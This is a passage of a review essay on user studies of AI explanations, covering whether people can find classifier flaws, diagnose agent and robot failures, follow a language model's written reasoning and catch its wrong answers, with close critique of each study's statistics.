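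The earlier study's results were more encouraging for concepts and training examples. For pictures with a planted background, 91% of the most influential 1% of training examples had the same kind of fault. But the researchers already knew which fault to count. Similarly, TCAV can only test concepts that the user supplies, so it can reveal that a classifier relies on snow only if the user thinks to test for snow.

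People also have to come across the fault. In the film-review experiment, the word "movie" appeared in fewer than 3.3% of reviews, and the explanations for the other reviews did not reveal the problem. Someone who inspected 20 random reviews would have at most a 49% chance of seeing one with the word. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 90 reviews. Idahl and colleagues therefore criticise studies that show people only faulty cases, because nobody could select those cases without already knowing the fault.

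### Spotting a single wrong answer

Once a model is in use, people mostly have to judge its outputs one at a time. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods for image classifiers. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction from four, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. An explanation can therefore make a wrong label more believable, because it always presents some evidence for that label.

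People did much better in a small study reported in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026). The system in the study answers questions about a scanned page, such as the name of a university in a letter. It marks relevant areas with a heatmap, draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and reads the answer only from inside that box.

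Seventeen people, most of them students, judged six of the system's answers, of which four were right and two wrong. They accepted 88% of the right answers and rejected 91% of the wrong ones, a d-prime of about 2.5. They then saw six new questions with the heatmap and the box but without the system's answer. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the system had been right, and 15% when it had been wrong.

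Indrehus and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are useful without creating false confidence. In the second part, people's confidence averaged 3.4 out of 7 when the system had been wrong, compared with 6.4 when it had been right. But participants could also see the page itself, so some could presumably have answered correctly just by reading it, and there was no group without explanations to compare them with. The 15% could even be a sign of harm, if a badly placed box kept people from finding an answer elsewhere. The wrong cases may also have been harder. Each part had only two of them, so the study provides little evidence about how people would handle the system's other errors.

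The task probably explains much of the difference from the HIVE results. A person can read the text in the box and check whether it answers the question, but a map highlighting a bird's wing helps people check the species only if they already know what that species' wing should look like.

### Why people need to know something about the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that this kind of knowledge is essential. Most explanation methods compute an explanation from the model and the input, without access to the correct answer. The explanation therefore contains no further information about whether the output is wrong:

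P(wrong | input, model, explanation) = P(wrong | input, model)

To recognise an error, a person has to compare the explanation with knowledge from outside the model. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge "intuition" and give the example of an alien who doesn't understand human language. If the alien sees that a classifier highlights "basketball" when it assigns articles to the sports category, the alien can learn to predict the classifier's outputs, but it can't tell whether "basketball" is a good reason for the label.

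According to Chen and colleagues, explanations help by prompting people to use what they know. They may recognise that a model relies on irrelevant information, or that it uses relevant information in the wrong direction. For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely would doubt a model that treats education as a sign of higher risk.

People can also mistake a useful cue for a flaw. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helped to identify fake ones. The fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to mention the city rather than a particular street. Someone who rejected the model for using the word would be objecting to a cue that worked, at least in that collection.

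The formal argument assumes that the model's output already makes the best use of all the information in the model about the correct answer, which may not be true of real models. If a network's internal activity showed that it was likely to be wrong, an explanation could reveal this, and even the alien could learn to use it. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, is an extreme example. Chen and colleagues suggest adding outside information, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word.

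Their argument also concerns single outputs. If people already know the correct label, they can see an error without an explanation. Explanations can still help them find a defect in the model as a whole, as they did in the husky experiment.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they disguised the information about each case so that participants couldn't use their intuitions. These participants agreed with the model's predictions more often. Participants who could use their intuitions agreed more often when the explanation matched those intuitions. The researchers say that this supports their argument but doesn't test it directly. The second result also suggests how a plausible explanation could persuade people to accept a wrong output.

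### From diagnosis to repair

People can correctly identify a concept that a model should not use and still make the model worse by removing that concept. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark spurious concepts in two types of classifier that compute their labels from concepts. PIP-Net represented each concept by a set of image patches, while Post-hoc CBM used words such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

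The researchers used two datasets with known spurious correlations. In one, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land, because relying on the background causes errors there.

| Classifier and images | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining after removal | CBDebug after removal |
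|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed Post-hoc CBM on both collections. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that Post-hoc CBM had so few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, that it depended heavily on the spurious ones. Ordinary retraining let the classifier replace the removed concepts with new spurious ones, such as the background concepts "water" and "bamboo" on Waterbirds.

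Their procedure, CBDebug, uses people's choices to change the training. It gives more weight to images that break the spurious pattern, such as a waterbird on land. It also adds the unwanted concepts to images that follow the pattern, so that the concepts no longer indicate the label. This improved performance on the worst group in all four cases, but the results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds.

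The same human choices led to accuracies from 13.9% to 51.9% depending on the retraining procedure, so a repair score reflects both that procedure and the people's choices. When a language model instead of people chose the spurious concepts for Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about as good as with human choices. The concepts were already in words, and identifying the spurious ones took only general knowledge, such as knowing that a beach is not part of a bird.

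## Testing whether people can find why an agent failed

A classifier makes one decision about each input, while an agent, such as a robot or a program that writes and runs code, works through a task in many steps, each building on the ones before it.

The step where a failure began can be hard to spot. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that made a wrong click at step 12, landed on an irrelevant web page, and went wrong again while trying to recover. Anyone reading the log would probably notice the failed recovery before the click, which looked like an ordinary step. Language models also often mistake the step where an error becomes visible for its root cause. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model named the wrong step as the root cause 173 times, and 47.4% of those answers were the step where the error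 became visible.

A failure can also have several causes. *DCFA* (2026) describes a run with errors at steps 8, 9 and 12. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have limited the damage without preventing the failure. *DCFA* names step 12 as the decisive error because correcting it would help most, but someone else could reasonably blame the step where the errors began.

People who agree on what happened may still disagree on what the agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a task that one analyst thinks should start with a web search, while another accepts starting with code. In up to about 60% of cases, the paper's expert annotators disagreed on which step caused the failure.

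### Three ways to establish the correct answer

To score people's diagnoses, researchers need a correct answer to compare them with. They can plant the fault, ask experts to label the step that caused the failure, or change a step and rerun the agent.

Researchers plant errors in agent runs much as they do in classifiers. They replay a recorded run up to a chosen step, insert one error and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the Who&When Pro collection contains 12,326 labels made this way. Exact replay of the earlier steps matters because an agent that restarts may act differently before it reaches the planted error.

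Tests that plant a single error have a drawback, because real failed runs often contain several. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents for web and file tasks. It counted 295 separate failures, and 68% of the runs had at least two. People who can find a single planted error may do much worse on runs like these.

Experts can label failures that occur naturally. Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs, first marking everything that went wrong in each run and then choosing the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours in total. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average kappa was 0.89. Barke and colleagues cite this as evidence that their failure categories are well defined, so it may not reflect agreement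 on which step contained the chosen failure.

The three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) agreed less. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed on a single label, but this doesn't prove that the other answers were wrong.

Which step is labelled as the cause of a failure also depends on how "cause" is defined. In one run, the label in an earlier collection, Who&When, marks a failure from which the agents recovered by using a different tool. Barke and colleagues blamed a later step that involved a made-up file path. To avoid choosing a single answer, In and colleagues record the share of annotators who blamed each step. A user study could do the same and give credit for any step that several experts consider a cause.

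Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a log. They cite a catalogue of agent failures showing that lapses in checking were also common in successful runs. An expert who sees a skipped check in a failed run may blame the failure on it, even though agents often skip checks and still succeed.

Changing a step and rerunning the agent tests the cause directly. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step with a corrected version and recomputes everything that follows. It tries three corrections and holds the step responsible if at least one turns the failure into a success. This is close to the definition of a root cause, but several steps may qualify, or none. The method found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%).

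A successful correction also doesn't prove that the original step was wrong. Replacing an agent's final answer with the right one would always turn failure into success, wherever the error began. Researchers also can't always rerun the agent. Bonagiri and colleagues reran it for programming tasks, but for arithmetic, question answering and medical browsing they relied on a prediction of what would have happened.

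Reruns can also differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from copies of each state. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The differences did not change any final outcome in this test, but in other settings researchers could mistake luck for the effect of a correction. They can check for this by also rerunning the agent without the correction.

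The safest approach for a user study is probably to plant a fault and confirm that the agent succeeds without it. Researchers can then add some natural failures labelled by experts to test whether people can diagnose those too.

### The coffee-making agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with planted faults in which pictures of what an agent expected to see helped people considerably. The agents had learned to make coffee in a simple video game through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The recipes were fictional and included ingredients such as lava, so knowing how to make real coffee was little help. The researchers trained the agents in worlds that never changed, then altered one thing in each world so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently.

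The explanations came from a reverse world model, a network that works backwards from an outcome. Suppose the agent walked past a stove it should have used. An ordinary world model can predict what would have happened if the agent had used the stove. The reverse model starts from that predicted result and generates a picture of the earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen the stove.

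All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. One snapshot showed the moment the agent left the best route, and the others showed random moments. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw the generated picture beside each snapshot. To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

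| Change to the agent's world | Correct with explanations | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 10 of 37 (27%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 11.9 |
| Essential object moved | 32 of 37 (86%) | 11 of 33 (33%) | 12.8 |
| Essential object obstructed | 23 of 37 (62%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4.4 |
| Essential object removed | 31 of 37 (84%) | 14 of 33 (42%) | 7.0 |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. When an essential object had moved, 32 people with explanations were right and 5 were wrong, so their odds were 6.4. Without explanations, 11 were right and 22 were wrong, so the odds were 0.5. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

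odds ratio = (32 / 5) / (11 / 22) = 6.4 / 0.5 = 12.8

People with explanations were right 86% of the time, which is 2.6 times the comparison rate of 33%. The 12.8 figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, and it is imprecise in a study of this size, with an approximate 95% interval from 3.9 to 42.

The odds ratio for the removal of a non-essential object is almost as high, at 11.9, but only one person without explanations found the answer. If a second had, the ratio would have fallen to 5.7. Even with explanations, only 27% of people succeeded, presumably because few of them suspected an object that the recipe didn't need. A high odds ratio can make a problem look solved when most people still fail, so readers need the percentages as well.

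All four differences were statistically significant. The separate tests are sound because each person gave only one answer per case. People with explanations also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. This is strong evidence that the pictures helped.

It is less clear that participants learned how the agent made decisions, because they could compare a snapshot with the generated picture and look for the difference. The group without explanations had no picture of the unaltered world, and a plain "before" picture might have helped them as much. A third group given such pictures would have shown whether the reverse world model added anything.

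Participants also got credit only for naming the immediate cause, the change to the agent's world. As with the husky classifier, a deeper cause was the training, during which the agent's world had never changed.

### A report that names the cause

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested explanations that state the root cause in words. Joshi ran a GPT-4-based coding agent on programming problems 87 times, varying the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts allowed. The agent failed 32 times. A second system, also based on GPT-4, sorted each failure into a category and wrote a report with a flowchart, a root cause and recommended fixes.

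The participants were ten software developers and ten people in product management, design and data annotation. Each diagnosed one failure with only the raw log, one with the log and an explanation from a general-purpose language model of their choice, and one with the report. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for accuracy.

| Participants and measure | Raw log | Log and language model | Report |
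|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: root-cause accuracy | 42 ± 15% | 68 ± 12% | 89 ± 8% |
| Technical: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Technical: quality of fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Non-technical: root-cause accuracy | 18 ± 12% | 52 ± 18% | 76 ± 11% |
| Non-technical: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Non-technical: quality of fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

These high scores may reflect answer leakage, because the report states a root cause that participants could simply copy. The system that classified the failures was right in 26 of 32 cases, or 81%. (The paper prints 82.1%, which would fit 23 of 28.) If the failures in the study were typical, someone who copied every diagnosis would be right about 81% of the time. Participants who had the report averaged 82.5% accuracy across both groups. The similarity could be a coincidence, but the study can't rule out copying.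 It could have tested for copying by including some of the six misclassified failures and checking whether participants rejected the wrong diagnosis.

The ratings of the proposed fixes have the same problem. The two expert raters noted that the better ones drew directly on the report's recommendations.

The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the design. Each person saw one failure per condition, so right-or-wrong marking would give that person either 0% or 100%. The average of ten such scores has to be a multiple of ten, but none of the six published averages is. The standard deviations are far too small as well. For n people with right-or-wrong scores and a success rate of p,

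standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) × n / (n − 1))

If ten people are each scored right or wrong, the sample standard deviation of their scores is 33 percentage points at a success rate of 89% and 52 points at 42%. The published figures are 8 and 15 points.

Participants may have been able to earn partial credit, or may have answered several questions about each failure. The published figures could instead be mislabelled standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and would be about 10 and 16 points in these two cases, but this is less likely because mislabelling would not explain an average of 42%. Joshi describes how the experts rated fixes but gives no rule for scoring root causes. If naming the right category earned credit, the report had an advantage over the log because it used the same categories.

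It is also unclear what the correct answers were. A table lists one planning failure among the 32 runs, but the discussion gives 43.8%, which would be 14. The table also lists 18 runs in which the agent exceeded its limit on attempts without making progress. Those 18 and 14 planning failures would account for all 32 runs, leaving none for the other three categories.

"Exceeded the limit" is a doubtful root cause because it describes how a run ended. Joshi allowed some runs only one or two attempts, and notes that these tight limits caused failures even when the agent's first approach was sound. The root cause of those failures was the limit itself, which a rerun with a higher limit could have confirmed.

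Finally, each person saw one failure per condition, so an easy failure can make a condition look good. Joshi randomised the order of the conditions but doesn't report rotating the failures among them. The study makes it plausible that people get an answer faster from a structured report than from a raw log, but it provides little evidence that they become better at diagnosis.

### Working out an agent's goal

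People did much worse in a study in which most of the explanations did not reveal the answer. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what an agent was trying to achieve. Being able to identify an agent's goal is useful for diagnosing failures, because an agent may misbehave when its training has rewarded the wrong thing.

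The researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose among the four goals, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, then rated how easy the goal was to identify and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

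| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they did barely better than guessing with it. When they said they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecast received the lowest ratings for ease and understanding but came second in accuracy.

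Accuracy varied widely between goals. With the forecast, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. With the sentence, they identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but they also chose survival more often than any other goal, whichever agent they saw. Choosing survival so often raises the score for that goal even if people can't tell the agents apart.

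Saliency maps misled people. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expected an agent with a given goal to look at different parts of the screen than it did.

The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the video's 53% is due to the way the method selects its clips. Any clip of the same agent playing might have revealed its goal equally well. Participants only had to recognise a goal from a short list, not diagnose a failure, which makes the poor results with the other methods more discouraging.

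### Finding the cause and finding the remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, scored cause and remedy separately. In their simulation, a robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter but stopped because of one of six faults. For instance, another object might be blocking its view. The researchers analysed the results of 70 people without expertise in robots, in five groups of 13 to 15. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with the kind of explanation assigned to their group:

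- **No explanation.**
- **Action:** the robot could not find the object.
- **Action and reason:** it could not find the object because the object was hidden from view.
- **Action and history:** it had finished scanning its surroundings but could not find the object.
- **Action, reason and history:** all of the above.

For each failure, participants chose a cause and a solution, and the researchers measured how much each person improved on their first six answers. Explanations with a reason helped participants identify causes significantly more than no explanation (p = 0.0012) or the action alone (p = 0.014). They also helped participants choose solutions better than no explanation did (p = 0.007). Including the robot's last completed action had a significant overall effect on finding causes (p = 0.04) but not on finding solutions (p = 0.25).

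A second experiment with 41 people used failures in an office and explanations written by a neural network. The explanations helped people find causes (p = 0.0005), but the improvement in solutions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Hand-written explanations improved solutions significantly (p = 0.038).

The evidence of a benefit is therefore firmer for causes than for solutions, even though each cause in the study had exactly one solution, so anyone who had learned the pairs could have named the solution once they knew the cause. But p-values don't measure the size of a benefit, and Das and colleagues did not test whether people improved more on causes than on solutions. The explanations with a reason stated the cause, so participants could copy that answer, while they still had to work out the solution.

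In a later study, *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people three videos of a robot failing to put a screw into a container called a caddy. In one video the robot said only that it could not complete its task, in another it said which action had failed but not why, and in the third it said why. The table gives the share of people who picked the correct cause.

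| Cause of the failure | No details | Which action failed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, the robot in the second condition said it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52% of people chose "could not detect the screws" as the cause, compared with 5% of those who heard no details. They mistook the visible symptom for the cause, much like the language model in *AgentTrace*.

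The robot also gave its reasons before attempting the action that would fail, earlier than the other explanations came, so timing may have contributed to the difference. Of the 186 people, 127 preferred the explanation that gave the reason, so preference and diagnostic success agreed in this study.

### Scoring diagnosis, repair and time separately

A person can diagnose a failure correctly without knowing how to fix it, or fix it without knowing what caused it. For example, someone might give the coding agent more attempts because that often works. A single score combining diagnosis and repair would not distinguish this person from someone who understood the failure but proposed a poor fix.

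The right repair also depends on what the person can change. In the coffee study, a user could put an object back in its place, while a developer could retrain the agent in more varied worlds. Singh and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help people control the agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this, because participants only had to name the change, not reverse it.

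Expert ratings are a reasonable first check of a proposed fix, but rerunning the agent with the fix is a better test. The agent may succeed or fail by chance, so researchers need several reruns with the fix and several without it. If an agent that failed once succeeds in 4 of 10 reruns without the fix and 5 of 10 with it, there is hardly any evidence that the fix works. Researchers should also try the fix on other tasks, because it may cause failures there.

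Average time can be misleading when it includes both right and wrong answers. Joshi calls the measure "time to understand", but technical participants with the raw log averaged 8.4 minutes and only 42% accuracy, so many of them presumably never understood the failure. If everyone in one group gave a wrong answer after two minutes and everyone in another found the cause after six, the first group would be three times as fast even though nobody in it had found the cause.

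The time people take doesn't reliably indicate their accuracy either. In the coffee study, explanations raised the overall success rate from 27% to 65%, but the average time per case barely changed (3.55 minutes with explanations and 3.68 without). Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.33) between time and accuracy. The share of people who have found the correct cause by a given time, such as five minutes, is more informative. Quick wrong answers don't raise that share, and people who never find the cause are still included in the total.

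## Testing readers of a language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out a series of reasoning steps even if it reached its answer in some other way. The text reads like a person's account of how they worked something out, so, unlike a saliency map, it doesn't seem to need interpreting. Readers may therefore assume that each step led to the next and the last one to the answer.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words so far, so this reasoning can influence the answer. A justification written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, although it may still correctly describe what did. Users often see neither the full reasoning nor a plain justification. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, and companies tend to show what looks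 like a summary.

### Which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier steps a later step in a model's reasoning depends on. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had each worked on school arithmetic problems, 15 in all. To find the actual dependencies, they deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence. If the new version meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They removed randomness from the model's word choice, so only the deletion could cause a change.

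Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a language model's reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. The target depended on exactly one of them, and as a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background or frequent use of AI made no detectable difference. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on 40% of those questions.

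In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though the obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

This example also shows that someone could fail the test and still know which facts the model's final answer depends on. The length of the sprint was still in the problem itself, so deleting the restatement made little difference. Deleting "let me break this down" changed which sentence came next, but not necessarily the model's conclusion. Levy and colleagues also did not compare the model's reasoning with human writing, and people might be just as bad at guessing how a person's notes would change after a deletion.

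Participants scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that people followed a sensible rule that led them to the wrong sentences. But the test had only 50 questions, split between the two models, so a different set of questions could have given quite different scores.

### What readers rate highly

Reasoning that helps a model can be unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. The training examples included one of four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a correct argument that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate after training on R1's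 reasoning.

For each kind, a separate group of 25 people then rated five examples. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 for how easily people could follow each step, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's arguments. (The paper calls these medians, but they are presumably averages, since a median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46.) R1's reasoning also scored 4.65 for mental demand, while the other three kinds scored below 3. R1 tends to write at great length, so these ratings may reflect the amount of text as much as its content.

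The program's arguments also scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had written them. Two questions meant to measure faithfulness measured plausibility instead. They were about whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it fitted the facts provided, and people can judge both without knowing anything about the model.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, looked for a link between people's ratings of written reasoning and its effect on other models. They gave five models the same medical calculations and the same reasoning, after removing any sentence that stated the answer. A single model wrote some of this reasoning. For the rest, two models proposed candidates for each sentence, and a third selected the one it gave the highest probability. Pairs of models gave the same answer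 25% of the time without any reasoning and 66% of the time with the most effective kind of shared reasoning.

The models often agreed on a wrong answer. No kind of reasoning raised their average accuracy above about 41%, so when they agreed in 66% of comparisons, they must have given the same wrong answer in at least a quarter of all comparisons.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated reasoning from four sources, two single models and two combinations of models. They rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed, and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the texts from most to least understandable. Reasoning that produced more agreement between models tended to get higher ratings, and ratings correlated more strongly with agreement than with accuracy.

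This link is weak evidence because it rests on only four model configurations, and Pal and colleagues advise caution for the same reason. Two rankings of four items would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The differences in ratings between the sources are also less certain than the published tests suggest, because fifteen people rating five problems each should give 75 pairs of ratings per comparison, but the tests used 375. Participants also didn't have to use the reasoning to do anything, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge. High ratings and agreement between models could result from clear reasoning or from reasoning that is merely persuasive.

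### Predicting answers to changed questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies simulatability to written explanations through a stricter test called counterfactual simulatability, in which a reader uses an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does say so, the false explanation is still a good guide to its answers.

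In a real case, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it led to a wrong prediction.

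To test an explanation, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions. People then inferred the model's answer to each one, or said that the explanation didn't settle it. Two scores use only the questions that it did settle:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers / questions the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

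Suppose the BLT explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to six of ten questions, and four of those predictions are right. Its precision is 4/6, or 67%. Generality depends on how similar the six questions are to one another. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six such words, so their similarity is 0.5. If all six questions were this similar, generality would be 0.5. An explanation that also let the reader predict answers about other countries and foods would have higher generality.

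On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise than a justification written after it, but found no clear difference. GPT-4's precision was 81.1% for reasoning and 83.9% for justifications.

Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, which people rated separately (correlation 0.012). Noise in both measures would weaken any correlation, but this one would stay close to zero even after a generous correction. Precision was also unrelated to generality, so an explanation that settles many different questions is no more likely to settle them correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

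The 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because there was no baseline condition. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added one. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

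Hong and Roth describe this as an improvement in people's ability to anticipate the model, but the evidence that people became more confident is much stronger. Their analysis of participants' comments is more informative. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. They did harm when they included a convincing detail that was unrelated to the model's next answer, and some people then abandoned a correct prediction.

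Language models that took the same test gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These averages also cover explanations from two other models, but a study without human participants would clearly have made the explanations look much more helpful.

### Catching wrong answers

Several studies from 2026 tested whether written explanations help people notice that a model is wrong, and their results differ. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges because the participants, who had finished high school, could follow them but mostly not solve them. Each of the 125 participants judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

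One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either R1's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a justification, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column gives d-prime, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, calculated here from the published percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | D-prime |
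|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their d-prime, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher than that of people who saw two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that only the two-sided arguments really helped people make this distinction, and that reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct.

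The two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the drop from 54% to 47% could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives some independent support for two-sided arguments. When a model's guess was wrong, people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments.

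Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the justifications helpful, which a different model had written, but only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning texts. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Bad reasoning may therefore be a useful warning if people can recognise it.

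*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive justification. The justifications made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did make people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

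The best result for written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Four groups of 20 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, and people who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the model alone. Explanations written by human experts raised the score to only 55.5%.

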